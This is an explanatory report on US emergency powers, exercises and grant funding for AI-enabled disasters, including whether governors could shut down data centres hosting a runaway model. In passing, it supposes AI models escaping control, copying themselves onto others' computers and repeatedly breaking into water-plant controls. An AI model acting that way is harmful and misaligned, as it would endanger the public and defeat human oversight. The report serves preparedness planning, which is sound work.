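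In October, a cyberattack disrupted telephones in North Platte, Nebraska, and led surrounding Lincoln County to close its offices early, though 911 kept working (DysruptionHub, *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones*, 2026). Governor Jim Pillen issued an emergency proclamation that let the head of the state's National Guard send the Guard's cyber team (KFAB, *Nebraska Governor Signs Emergency Proclamation After Cyber Security Incident*, 2026).

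Winona County, Minnesota, is the best documented case because the state has given dollar figures for it. Ransomware hit the county on January 22 and again on April 7, and Governor Walz sent the National Guard after the second attack. On December 4 he approved state disaster aid for both attacks, according to MPR News' *Gov. Walz authorizes state disaster aid for Winona County cyberattacks* (2026). The state will pay 75% of the eligible costs, or just under $150,000 for the January attack and about $217,000 for the April one.

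Winona County had also paid a ransom of more than $128,000 in January, which the state won't cover. Counting the ransom, state aid comes to less than half the cost of that first attack, although insurance paid some of the rest. The county waited more than ten months for a decision on the aid, so it had to find the money before any state aid arrived.

In most of these cases, the governor provided a team of specialists. That works when one county needs help, but one or two such teams could not cover forty counties at once. None of the governors had to establish whether AI was involved before acting.

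No president appears to have made a Stafford Act declaration for a cyberattack. When ransomware stopped the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, federal officials used a different power to let fuel-truck drivers work longer hours in 17 states and Washington, DC.

### The federal "significant incident" declaration

Congress created a separate declaration for cyber events in November 2021. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the secretary of homeland security can declare a "significant incident" when a cyber event has done, or is likely to do, demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy, or public health and safety, and existing resources are not enough to deal with it. The secretary must consult the National Cyber Director and can't delegate the decision. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it.

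The declaration opens a fund that can pay for malware analysis, searching networks for intruders, replacement hardware and software, and contract technicians. State and local governments can receive this help directly or as grants. *Senate Report 117-257*, on a bill to create the declaration, describes the technical help as voluntary, so a county could turn it down. The fund is for repairing systems and doesn't cover cots, bottled water or a hospital's overtime.

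The definition is very useful for an AI emergency because it lets the secretary act when an incident is "likely to occur imminently". If federal officials learned that a runaway model had reached the software of a company supplying pump controls, they could pay for technicians before any pump stopped. The definition covers a model that breaks into computers, because it depends on what happens to the computers, not who or what caused it. It probably doesn't cover a faulty update that a vendor installs with permission, since federal law generally defines an incident as an act done without authority or in breach of security rules.

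The secretary has apparently never used this power. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025), which reproduces a federal budget record, shows $19.95 million of the fund's 2023 money carried forward into fiscal year 2026. OpenOMB shows the same amount for the 2024 money. Congress had provided $20 million for each year, so almost none of it had been spent. The secretary could have made a declaration without spending money, but must publish each declaration in the Federal Register within 72 hours, so one would be hard to miss.

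Several large attacks have occurred in that time. Perhaps officials thought their ordinary budgets were sufficient, or perhaps nobody wanted to be first. In any case, those two years' funds would pay for only about 140 attacks as expensive as Winona County's in April, and the United States has more than 3,000 counties.

### COVID-19 and the limits that followed

COVID-19 prompted the broadest use of the Stafford Act. On March 13, 2020, President Trump declared a nationwide emergency without waiting for governors to request it, and then issued the first major disaster declarations for an infectious disease. By March 2021, all fifty states, five territories, Washington, DC, and two tribes had one, according to the Congressional Research Service. The declarations funded vaccination, emergency medical care, food, shelter in places such as hotel rooms, and the National Guard.

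The Stafford Act's definition of a major disaster doesn't mention epidemics, so the COVID-19 declarations depended on treating the virus as a natural catastrophe. It is less clear that this reading would cover a pathogen that someone designed with AI and released on purpose. A president who wanted to declare a major disaster could argue that an epidemic is a natural process however it starts. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, are a less encouraging precedent because they led to no Stafford Act declaration. But that attack was small, and anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person.

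Governors used their own declarations to close businesses and keep people at home, often renewing them for months. Courts and legislatures then began to limit these powers:

- In May 2020 the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down a stay-at-home order because the state's top health official had issued it without going through the procedure for making rules. In March 2021 it ruled that the governor could not keep declaring new emergencies over the same pandemic to get round a 60-day limit.
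- In October 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the governor had lacked authority to extend the emergency after April 30 without the legislature. It also threw out an older law that had allowed open-ended emergencies.
- In May 2021 Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution to end a governor's disaster declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.
- Kentucky's legislature limited many of the governor's emergency orders to 30 days, and the state's highest court let the law take effect in August 2021.
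- Florida limited local emergency orders that restrict people or businesses to seven days at a time and 42 in total, with an exception for hurricanes and other weather.

These limits would make little difference in a four-day blackout, but they would matter if an AI system kept returning to computer networks for months, or if a state wanted to keep water plants off the internet until specialists had checked every machine. Nevada took about four weeks to recover from an ordinary ransomware attack, longer than Pennsylvania allows an emergency declaration to last without a vote. Florida's exception for weather would not help a county dealing with an AI-enabled disaster.

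Legislators may well vote for an extension if the danger is obvious, but with AI it might not be. Suppose a governor disconnects a large data centre because federal officials believe a runaway model is on its machines. After a month, nobody has been hurt, the operator is losing millions of dollars a day, and outside experts disagree about whether the model was ever there. Even if the shutdown had prevented harm, the lack of injuries would look much like evidence that it had been unnecessary. Public health officials faced the same problem in counties where closures came before many people had fallen ill.

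The governor would also have trouble producing proof. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's logs or in classified federal reports, and publishing it might help an attacker. A judge can read secret evidence in private, but a legislature voting on whether to extend the declaration can't easily do so.

There is still a good case for these limits. The power to close computer facilities indefinitely on secret evidence would be dangerous, and a governor might use it against a company out of a grudge. Planners should accept the deadlines and prepare for them. A governor's office could arrange in advance confidential briefings for a few legislative leaders, and check how quickly it could call the legislature back into session. The Wisconsin ruling on the health official's order suggests that a statewide order should come from the governor rather than from a chief information officer, whose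 authority a court might read narrowly.

### What a governor could order

Officials would need the most legal certainty for a loss of control, because containing a runaway AI system may require shutting down machines they don't own. The table sorts possible orders by how clearly the law seems to authorize them. State laws differ, so each state's attorney general would have to check the entries.

| Order | Likely legal basis | How settled it is |
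|---|---|---|
| Disconnect state agencies' networks | The governor's authority over the executive branch | Little doubt |
| Take over fuel, generators or water tankers, with payment | Requisition clauses in emergency laws | Fairly settled |
| Clear people out of a data centre | Evacuation powers | Fairly settled, but the machines keep running |
| Cut grid power to a data centre | Emergency and utility law | Some precedent, for power shortages |
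| Order the operator to switch off its machines | General emergency powers | Untested |
| Stop a model running in another state | None over the machines themselves | Probably beyond a governor's reach |

Even the easiest order, to disconnect "state networks", may miss some important machines. Courts, legislatures and independently elected officials often run their own systems, and local governments nearly always do. This separation limits the damage from an attack. In Nevada, the secretary of state's office mostly used separate servers and kept working through the attack.

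Requisition laws can be very broad. California's lets the governor "commandeer or utilize" private property and personnel during a state of emergency, provided the state pays their reasonable value. The law exempts newspapers and broadcasters but not computing companies. A governor could use it to obtain fuel for hospitals or the services of a cybersecurity firm.

### Could a state make a data centre stop?

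No governor appears to have ordered a data centre to shut down because of what an AI model was doing, so no court has ruled on such an order. Governors may have this power, because many emergency laws let them issue whatever orders are needed to protect life. They used those laws to close thousands of businesses in 2020, including hair salons, and the case for closing a data centre seems stronger if its machines are attacking a hospital.

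The operator could argue that the emergency law never mentions computing, that the state had to give it a hearing before the shutdown, or that the state owed it compensation. Courts have long allowed officials to act first in a real emergency and hold the hearing afterwards, so the lack of a prior hearing would probably not defeat the order. Compensation is harder to predict. States often don't have to pay when they stop a use of property that endangers the public, but they normally do when they take property for their own use. A shutdown looks more like stopping a dangerous use, unless it turns out that the model wasn't there.

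Some states have made it harder to justify restricting computing in an emergency. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires any state restriction on the lawful use of private computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A restriction needed to stop an attack on a hospital should meet that test. Switching off a whole data centre because one customer's machines might be infected could fail it, since officials could isolate those machines instead.

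Texas has gone further than most states towards a usable emergency power to shut down data centres. A 2025 law requires large new electricity users, including data centres, to be ready to disconnect from the grid during electricity shortages. The same switches could cut grid power to a data centre running a runaway model, but the law covers only shortages, and most data centres would carry on with their own generators. Even after an order to the electricity company, someone at the data centre would therefore have to turn off the machines, or at least disconnect them from the network.

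Disconnecting a county's internet service could stop people from reaching 911, because telephone calls now often travel over the internet. California generally requires officials to get a court order before interrupting telephone service, with a narrow exception for immediate danger to life.

The same building might also host hospital records, a dispatch system or banking services, so the governor's order should identify particular machines if possible. The state would also need a list of the essential services hosted in the building, which only the operator is likely to have.

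A governor has no authority over a building in another state. If an AI model runs in Virginia and causes damage in Ohio, Ohio's governor can disconnect Ohio's agencies, order local utilities to block the connection and ask Virginia for help. Ohio's attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to stop the model, if the company does enough business in Ohio to give the court jurisdiction. The order would bind the company wherever its machines were, but it would be useless against a criminal running a downloaded model or a model that had copied itself to computers without their owners' knowledge.

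Federal law could also override a state's order. Congress has passed no general law on who may shut down an AI model, so a company would have to argue that the order conflicted with some other federal law or burdened interstate commerce too heavily. A court would probably be more willing to uphold a two-day order than a two-month one. If the data centre also ran computers for the military, the state could not simply order the federal government to stop using them.

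Federal and state officials could disagree even when both want an AI system shut down. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the plan for oil spills put federal officials in command, while ordinary disaster plans start with local officials and work upwards. According to the Congressional Research Service, Admiral Thad Allen, who led the response, said that trying to reconcile the two systems during a disaster was "not a good business practice". Containing a runaway AI system would probably resemble the oil spill response, with national specialists giving the orders, while a county dealing with a power cut would follow its ordinary plan.

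California's expert advisers proposed a shutdown power in November, which suggests that they did not want to rely on the governor's existing powers. A statute could settle who may order a shutdown, what evidence they need, how long the order lasts and who pays if it was wrong. A state without such a statute would have to settle these questions in court while the machines were still running.

An operator would probably agree to a request from the state if it believed the danger was real, since it wouldn't want a runaway model on its machines either. The state can prepare for such a request without new legislation. In October 2026 Virginia's governor directed officials to write a statewide response plan for AI-related cyberattacks and to coordinate more closely with technology companies, according to StateScoop's *Virginia governor orders statewide plan to address AI cyberattacks* (2026). Virginia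 has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, and its planners could ask each large operator what evidence it would need before isolating a customer's machines. The attorney general's office could draft a court petition to use against operators that refuse.

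## Exercises

Exercises let governments practice using their plans, warning channels and legal powers before a disaster. Most American emergency agencies design them with the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), a shared method that FEMA publishes.

### From an objective to a correction

FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) organizes exercises in a cycle. Senior officials first set priorities for several years of exercises, often based on the gaps in their threat assessment. A planning team then writes a few objectives for each exercise. An objective such as "Reach the night operator of every water plant by radio within 30 minutes" is specific enough for two observers to agree on whether it was met, while "Test communications" is too vague to judge.

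The planners choose a scenario only after they have the objectives, because the scenario has to make people do what the objectives describe. They break it into timed events, known as injects. Events that don't require anyone to make a decision serve only as background. A master list gives the time of each event, the person who receives it and the response the planners expect.

During the exercise, evaluators watch without taking part and note what the players do and when. Right afterwards, while memories are fresh, everyone holds a short discussion called a hot wash. The evaluators then record their findings in the after-action report, which ends with an improvement plan that gives each correction an owner and a due date. The standard form, HSEEP's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), includes the information officials need to follow trends from one exercise to the next. FEMA expects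 organisations to improve their plans and capabilities by carrying out the corrections, after which the cycle starts again.

### Talking, coordinating and doing

Suppose a county wants to know whether its water district could run the pumps by hand. In a tabletop discussion, the district's manager says crews would do it, and a good facilitator asks how many people know how. Questions like this are often enough to expose a missing agreement, or two agencies that both expect to be in charge. But nobody tries to run the pumps, so the group can't learn whether the crews would succeed.

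In a functional exercise, staff work in their real operations centre with their usual phones and software, while controllers elsewhere play everyone outside it. The manager now has to reach the crews, who stay at home, and may discover that half the numbers on the list are out of date. In a full-scale exercise, the crews drive to the plant and turn the valves, and ambulances may carry volunteer casualties. Only this kind tests equipment, travel times and physical skill together, but it takes months to plan and pulls many people away from their normal work. A county can also hold a drill on a single task, such as running one pumping station by hand for a night.

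Even a full-scale exercise on an AI-enabled attack would have to be partly simulated. No county will cut off a town's water for practice, and letting an AI model attack a working utility would be reckless. Technicians can train on a simulated network, while everyone else responds to effects that an exercise controller announces.

### Crimson Contagion

In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed an influenza pandemic in a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. Two tabletops and a seminar led up to a functional exercise from August 13 to 16. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, and 87 hospitals. Twelve states took part: Arizona, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho,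 Illinois, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Mexico, New York, Pennsylvania and South Carolina.

In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of H7N9 bird flu in China and carried it home by air. The first American case appeared in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days later, when cases were still accelerating and the forecast was 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead. The government's stockpiled vaccines did not match the strain and could serve only as a first, priming dose.

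Federal plans named HHS as the lead agency for a pandemic, but some participants thought this meant HHS led the whole response, while others thought it led the medical work and FEMA managed the other consequences. They followed the second interpretation in the exercise, which caused confusion by the second day, when FEMA sent the White House its own briefing for senior leaders and some of the information differed from that in HHS's briefing. States didn't know whether to send requests to HHS's preparedness office, to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or to both. Many relied on the CDC staff already working in their state.

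Funding was just as unclear. HHS could not assign tasks to other federal agencies and had no ready funds to pay them. Participants doubted that the Stafford Act covered a pandemic, so they could not count on FEMA's disaster fund. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately, and warned that emergency money from Congress can take more than two months to arrive. Illinois and Chicago asked to redirect federal grants they already had. Federal officials agreed verbally to a 30-day release, but Illinois and Chicago could not use the money because they never received written approval. Colorado asked how it could use one of the same grants and got no guidance from the CDC.

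States also had trouble asking for supplies. HHS had no standard request form for masks, ventilators or antiviral drugs, so states described their needs in prose. Often nobody acknowledged these requests, so states sent them again, which added to the backlog. At least one state asked for its full allocation of ventilators and priming doses because it believed the federal government had already set them aside. HHS refused after assessing conditions there itself. The United States also could not make enough masks, needles or syringes for a severe pandemic, and HHS expected other countries to keep theirs.

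Some of the confusion came from the exercise itself. The CDC did not use all the systems it would use in a real pandemic, and HHS thought this partly explained why states heard so little from the CDC. Other parts of the exercise went well. HHS and FEMA leaders met every day and outlined how they would divide the work, and 24 of 29 invited agencies joined a White House meeting held online at short notice.

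Officials corrected little before COVID-19 arrived. HHS had a draft report by October 2019, according to the New York Times investigation *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, reprinted by Pulse Uganda. The final version is dated January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case. HuffPost, citing the same investigation, reported that the Trump administration had taken little action on many of the lessons. President Trump signed an order in September 2019 to speed up vaccine production, but for influenza.

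Five months was too short for the largest corrections. Only Congress could create the contingency fund that HHS wanted, and mask factories take longer than that to build. But the agencies could probably have agreed within weeks on a request form and a practice of confirming receipt, neither of which needed a new law. Officials did not settle two of the exercise's main questions, FEMA's role and the use of the Stafford Act, until March 2020, during the pandemic.

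HHS also kept the report from many people who could have learned from it. Its handling instructions restricted copies to those who needed to know and required them to lock away unattended copies. HHS released it in September 2020, in response to a public records request. Before then, an emergency manager in one of the 38 states that had not taken part would have had trouble getting a copy.

The participating states probably still benefited. Dozens of people from Connecticut's public health department took part in the exercise, and Government Technology reported that many of them were leading the state's response to COVID-19 within nine months.

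### Cyber Storm and GridEx

The Department of Homeland Security held its first national cyber exercise, Cyber Storm, in February 2006. CISA now runs it roughly every two years. More than 100 organisations, including several states, took part in the first exercise, and about 2,000 people took part in each of the 2020 and 2022 exercises.

In 2006 the players handled single attacks fairly well but tended to treat each as a separate incident, and they struggled to see what was happening across several industries. A state would face the same difficulty if malicious software hit dozens of water districts in one morning and each reported a local fault. Participants in later rounds repeatedly had related problems, especially over who should share information with whom and which agency does what.

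GridEx is the electricity industry's equivalent. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, holds it every two years through its information-sharing centre. About 450 organisations and 6,500 people took part in 2017, according to Daily Energy Insider, and 7,000 people took part in 2019. The number of organisations fell to just over 250 by 2023. GridEx VIII, in November 2025, drew more than 370, 48% more than in 2023, according to APPA (2025), the association of publicly owned utilities. That is still fewer than in 2017, if the organisers counted the same way.

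NERC's recommendations have been similar from one GridEx exercise to the next. After the 2017 exercise, NERC called for better information sharing. In 2019 it recommended that utilities prepare for complex collaboration with every level of government (NERC's *GridEx V Report Recommends Emergency Response Plan Reviews, Enhanced Cross-Sector Coordination*). In 2021 it recommended coordination with the natural gas companies that fuel many power plants (NERC's *Operational Communication, Collaboration and Coordination Key to Industry Success during an Event*), and after the 2023 exercise it recommended coordination between industry and federal governments. One objective for GridEx VIII, listed by the training company SANS, was to document people's backup methods for when their main communications fail.

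Participants may have learned from earlier exercises even if coordination problems keep being reported. The planners write a new scenario each time. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) describes one involving a sporting event, drones and military threats. People can also complain about coordination after any large exercise, however well it went. Nobody can tell whether the problem is shrinking without a fixed measure, such as the minutes it takes a utility to reach its state's operations centre.

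NERC has acted on at least one recommendation. Earlier reports called for more small utilities to take part, and participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose 70% in 2025, SecurityWeek (2025) reported. The organisers could largely do this themselves by making it easier to join, whereas better coordination requires hundreds of companies and governments to change what they do. Manny Cancel, who headed NERC's information-sharing centre, told reporters after the 2023 round that "we have no use" for lessons "if we don't put them into practice" (Daily Energy Insider). NERC released its lessons from GridEx VIII and its planned improvements for the 2027 round on March 2, 2026, according to APPA (2026).

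### Whether exercises improve performance

Exercises are popular, but research on their effectiveness is limited. Hsu, Jenckes and colleagues reviewed 21 studies in *Effectiveness of hospital staff mass-casualty incident training methods* (2004). They found signs that drills teach hospital staff the procedures and expose problems, but the studies were too weak for firm conclusions. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues reviewed a larger body of work in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017). Participants generally gained knowledge and confidence, but researchers had seldom checked how they performed in a real emergency.

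Participants' confidence after an exercise is a poor measure of how well they can perform, partly because an easy scenario is likely to produce the most confident participants. A dispatcher may leave a tabletop exercise feeling ready and still not know how to transfer calls to the next county.

A year before the May 2017 bombing of the Manchester Arena in England, a large terrorism exercise called Winchester Accord showed that the police duty officer would have too much to do at once in an attack. The police had time to correct this serious fault but had not done so by the night of the bombing. The duty officer was again overwhelmed, the emergency services failed to coordinate properly, and firefighters took more than two hours to reach the arena. The public inquiry criticised the police for not learning from the exercise.

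Emergency managers often reply that nobody can supply the proof researchers want, because disasters are too rare and varied for a controlled trial and much of the benefit comes from meeting people before having to rely on them. Officials in Boston credited years of joint exercises for their response to the 2013 marathon bombing, in which every casualty who reached a hospital survived. Boston also had a medical tent at the finish line and several major trauma centres nearby, so the case is consistent with exercises helping but doesn't prove that they did.

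A better argument for exercises is that finding a fault is useful in itself. If a tabletop exercise reveals that the only person who can order a shutdown has no deputy, the county can appoint one the next day without waiting for a study. By this argument, the value of an exercise depends on whether the fault is corrected. *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a FedScoop commentary on cyber exercises, recommends repeating the relevant test after a repair, because a closed repair ticket doesn't show that the defence improved. A county could therefore judge its exercise programme by the share of corrections it has both finished and retested. That measure is imperfect, since officials could list only easy corrections, but it is harder to inflate than a satisfaction survey.

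### Exercises about AI so far

CISA held the first federal tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours working through a simulated incident in an AI-enabled system. A second exercise, in San Francisco that September, dealt with an incident in the financial sector. CISA drew on both for a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and government can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents.

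In a July 2026 war game about a crisis over Taiwan, members of the House of Representatives responded to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the simulated attackers used AI. In October, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the organisers of another Taiwan exercise had concluded that Washington must prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services without setting off open war. In such an attack, a county could lose running water for days while federal officials were still deciding how to describe what had happened.

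The players in these exercises were mostly people who make national policy or secure computer systems. CISA's guests could practise sharing technical evidence, and the lawmakers could practise choosing a national response, but neither group would have to find water for a dialysis clinic. County emergency managers, water operators and dispatchers were probably absent or few, so the players could assume that local services would cope and probably go unchallenged.

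States and cities may have held their own AI exercises without publishing the results, since governments often restrict after-action reports. Virginia could hold one to test the plan for AI-related cyberattacks that its governor ordered in October, once officials finish it. Until states share their exercise materials, a county that wants to rehearse an AI scenario may have to write its own.

### A four-hour tabletop for a county

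The invented county of 60,000 people could run this exercise from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. The emergency manager invites the water district's manager and a night operator, the dispatch supervisor, the sheriff, a hospital administrator and the county's IT technician. She also invites a dispatcher from the neighbouring county, someone from the state's cyber team and a representative of the company that supplies the pump controls.

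The exercise has four objectives:

- identify who can order the pumps onto hand control, and staff them for 72 hours;
- keep answering emergency calls while the county's dispatch centre is out of service;
- check who is speaking when email and caller ID are unreliable;
- agree who approves reconnecting the pump controls, and on what evidence.

In the scenario, an attacker uses an AI model to get into the pump company's remote-access software, and from there into the water district and the dispatch centre. The facilitator doesn't mention AI until the fourth event, because real responders would not know at first that AI was involved. After a 15-minute briefing, the group spends 35 to 40 minutes on each event, with a short break after the third, and ends with a 20-minute hot wash.

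| Time in the room | What the facilitator announces | Decision it forces | Evidence the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | Tuesday, 5 a.m. The town's water tank has been emptying since midnight, but the control screen shows every pump running. | Whether to trust the screen, and who orders hand control | The name of the person with authority and a deputy; minutes taken to agree; whether anyone has their numbers on paper |
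| 9:55 | 7 a.m. Emergency calls cut off after one ring. The neighbouring county can take some, but its own system is slowing down. | Where to send the calls, and how to tell residents | A signed transfer agreement, or only an assumption; how many calls an hour the neighbour can take; a draft public message |
| 10:35 | 8:30 a.m. A caller with the sheriff's voice tells a radio station that the water is poisoned and everyone must leave town. The real sheriff is out of contact for 20 minutes. | Whether to issue a denial before reaching the sheriff | Who tried to verify the call and how; who approved the denial; minutes until the station had it |
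| 11:25 | 3 p.m. Pumps that crews had restarted stop again. The supplier reports that an AI agent is using a new account, and that forty other water districts want help. | How long to stay on hand control, and who gets water first | A roster with names for 72 hours; the number of trained operators; a written list of priority users |
| 12:05 | Wednesday, 10 a.m. The supplier offers a repair. Police want the machines untouched as evidence, and the hospital wants full water pressure. | Who approves reconnection, and what would make that person wait | The official's name; the conditions in writing; which system reconnects first |

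The evaluator needs facts, such as a signed agreement, rather than intentions, such as "We'd call the neighbours." When a participant promises to phone the state, the facilitator can ask them to dial the number on the spot, after warning the people at the other end that this is an exercise. The call takes a minute and turns part of the discussion into a real test.

The AI matters most in the fourth event, because the intruder comes back faster than the county expects. Planners should ask someone who follows AI security to check that the timing is believable. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed less than a day to take over AISI's whole test network, so a second break-in on the same afternoon, by an intruder who already knows the system, seems plausible.

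This event also produces the most useful number. Suppose the district has four pumping stations, and each needs two people at all times on hand control. With 12-hour shifts:

4 stations × 2 people × 2 shifts = 16 trained operators

If the district has nine people, it can staff only two stations around the clock, with one person to spare. The group then has to decide which parts of town lose water pressure. It may also need to truck in drinking water, up to twelve tanker loads a day for the whole county.

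After the exercise, the emergency manager writes the gap into the improvement plan in a form that someone can check. For example, the water district's manager will train seven more operators by June 30, and crews will run two stations by hand overnight in July. The dispatch supervisor will sign a transfer agreement with the neighbouring county by April 30. She will then send test calls to that county at 2 a.m. one night in May, without warning the night shift, and count how many are answered.

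## Money and staff

Fixing the faults that an exercise exposes costs money. The invented county would have to pay for training and overtime to carry out its improvement plan, which calls for seven more pump operators and a night of running two stations by hand. Counties rely partly on federal grants for work like this, and each grant has rules about which hazards it covers. Those rules influence what officials plan for. Craftsbury, Vermont, for example, left out attacks because FEMA would not fund projects against them.

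### What each grant can buy

The Emergency Management Performance Grant is the most flexible. FEMA (2026) offered $337.3 million through it in June 2026. Past recipients have used it to hire and train staff, buy generators and mobile command vehicles, and set up radio systems that several agencies can share. These help in any disaster, but the grant total comes to about one dollar per American. If the money were divided by population, the county of 60,000 would get about $60,000, which would not cover a full-time planner's salary and benefits in many places. The grant also normally requires an equal amount of state or local money.

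The Homeland Security Grant Program is three times as large but mostly funds terrorism-related projects. Federal officials also set spending priorities for it. For 2026, FEMA (2026) lists coordination between police agencies, cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, election integrity, border security and the protection of crowded places. In earlier rounds, recipients had to spend 30% of the money on such priorities, and GAO found that FEMA had not properly documented why it changed them, according to MeriTalk. *Counties and cities sue over counterterrorism grant rule changes* (Teale, 2026) reports that four local governments sued over the election conditions in August 2026.

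A planner worried about an AI-enabled attack on a water plant can apply for funding under the cybersecurity priority this year. Federal officials could make AI a separate priority by adding a line to next year's funding notice, and many planners would presumably respond by proposing AI projects. Officials could drop the cybersecurity priority just as easily.

Mitigation grants are mainly for natural hazards. In the summer of 2026, governments could apply for $1 billion from the Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme (BRIC) and $600 million for flood projects. Congress had assigned another $189 million to 125 projects that it named. Of the three, therefore, only BRIC was open to new projects unrelated to floods.

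| Grant | Latest amount | What it can buy | Use against AI-enabled disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Management Performance Grant | $337.3 million (2026) | Staff, training, generators, radios | Broad, but little money per county |
| Homeland Security Grant Program | Just over $1 billion (2026) | Planning, equipment and exercises connected to terrorism | Good for attacks, poor for accidents |
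| BRIC | $1 billion (2024 and 2025 rounds together) | Lasting protection against natural hazards | Measures that storms already justify |
| Flood Mitigation Assistance | $600 million (2024 round) | Flood projects | Almost none |
| State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program | $100 million authorised for 2025, nothing new since | Cybersecurity plans, equipment and training | Good for preventing break-ins |
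| Public Health Emergency Preparedness | About $735 million (2024) | Health department planners, laboratories, disease tracking | Good for biological attacks |

### How a grant brought cybersecurity into state plans

GAO's *Numerous Programs Provide Cybersecurity Support to State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Governments* (2023) identified 27 federal grant programmes that could pay for state and local cybersecurity, none of which existed mainly for that purpose. In November 2021, Congress created the dedicated State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program and authorised $1 billion for it over four years. The annual amount was $200 million in 2022, rising to $400 million in 2023 and falling to $100 million by 2025.

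To qualify, a state had to form a planning committee and write a cybersecurity plan covering 16 required elements. According to GAO's *DHS Implemented a Grant Program* (2025), CISA staff checked each plan against a list, noted the page on which each element appeared, and helped states fill in anything missing. States also had to pass at least 80% of the money to local governments, with part of it reserved for rural areas, and complete a yearly self-assessment.

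The local share of the cost rose from 10% in the first year's round to 40% in the fourth. Officials from six of the nine states and territories that GAO interviewed had trouble with this requirement, and one said that it kept small communities from taking part. FEMA can waive the share for hardship. Wisconsin's applicants owe nothing for the first three rounds but 40% for the fourth, according to the Wisconsin Division of Enterprise Technology's *Cybersecurity Grants*.

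The money and these conditions probably explain much of the increase in state planning. By the second year, 55 of the 56 eligible states and territories had applied. In 2019, the National Governors Association had found only 15 states with public plans for a disruptive cyberattack. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of plan differ and ransomware became much more common in between.

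### What states bought with it

By August 2024, the Department of Homeland Security had provided about $172 million to 33 states and territories for 839 projects. GAO sorted the projects by purpose:

| Main purpose | Projects | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, oversight and contractors | 52 | $12 million |
| Finding risks and replacing equipment | 284 | $43 million |
| Protection, such as training and stronger logins | 116 | $20 million |
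| Detecting intruders | 43 | $22 million |
| Responding to an attack | 8 | $1 million |
| Recovering from an attack | 3 | $250,000 |
| More than one purpose | 333 | $75 million |

Response and recovery together made up less than 1% of the spending, though some of the mixed projects may have included them. One of the three recovery projects funded a backup site and a fibre link for 911 calls, the kind of purchase an emergency manager would want most. The imbalance may reflect who chose the projects. All seven committees that GAO examined included the chief information officer and the chief information security officer, whose main job is to keep intruders out. A state that received money for AI risks could avoid the same result by giving emergency managers and water operators seats on the committee.

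GAO found that federal officials had followed the law in reviewing applications, but it did not test whether the networks had become harder to break into. Governing reported that a separate review found that most state and local governments fell short of recommended cybersecurity goals. CISA had also missed a September 2024 deadline to study whether to distribute the money by risk. Under the existing formula, every state gets at least 1% of each year's total, regardless of its risk.

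The money moved slowly. The $172 million was less than a third of what Congress had authorised for the first two years. None of the seven applicants in GAO's sample had progress to report for 2023, because they had not yet submitted projects or spent the funds. In August 2026 the Maryland Department of Emergency Management was still offering $4.9 million, including money from the 2023 round (*Maryland Announces Cybersecurity Funding Opportunities for State and Local Governments*, 2026). Yet Connecticut could pay for only half of the projects applicants requested in the first year. If an AI grant moved at the same pace, local governments would be installing defences chosen two or three years earlier to counter much weaker AI models.

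Officials in seven of the nine states and territories also worried about what would happen when the money ran out. One told GAO that small municipalities might be "deciding between spending on paving roads or cybersecurity practices". A grant can pay for new equipment once, but the town then has to pay for software subscriptions every year.

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program expired in September 2025. Congress revived its authority until January 30, 2026, without providing money for new grants, according to StateTech's *Congress Revives State and Local Cyber Grants* (2025). Quinlan (2026) reported in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* that a House bill to fund it until 2033 had stalled in the Senate. State and local associations have asked for $300 million for one year.

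AI has since become part of the argument for renewal. In November, technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee told Congress that small governments needed the money to defend against faster, AI-powered attacks (StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026)). The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would renew the programme and add a definition of artificial intelligence to the law. Recent attacks may also strengthen the case. After hackers hit water systems in nine states in the summer of 2026, federal and state lawmakers proposed new funding within weeks (Teale's *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (2026)).

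### Public health funding after 2001

Public health had already been through a longer cycle of this kind. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress greatly increased preparedness grants to state health departments. The main grant, which the CDC runs, exceeded $900 million in 2002. States used it to hire epidemiologists, equip laboratories and write plans for distributing medicines.

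By 2019 the grant had fallen to about $675 million, or roughly half its 2002 value after inflation. A companion programme for hospitals shrank from about $515 million to $275 million. Local health departments also lost tens of thousands of jobs after the 2008 recession, as cities and counties cut their own budgets.

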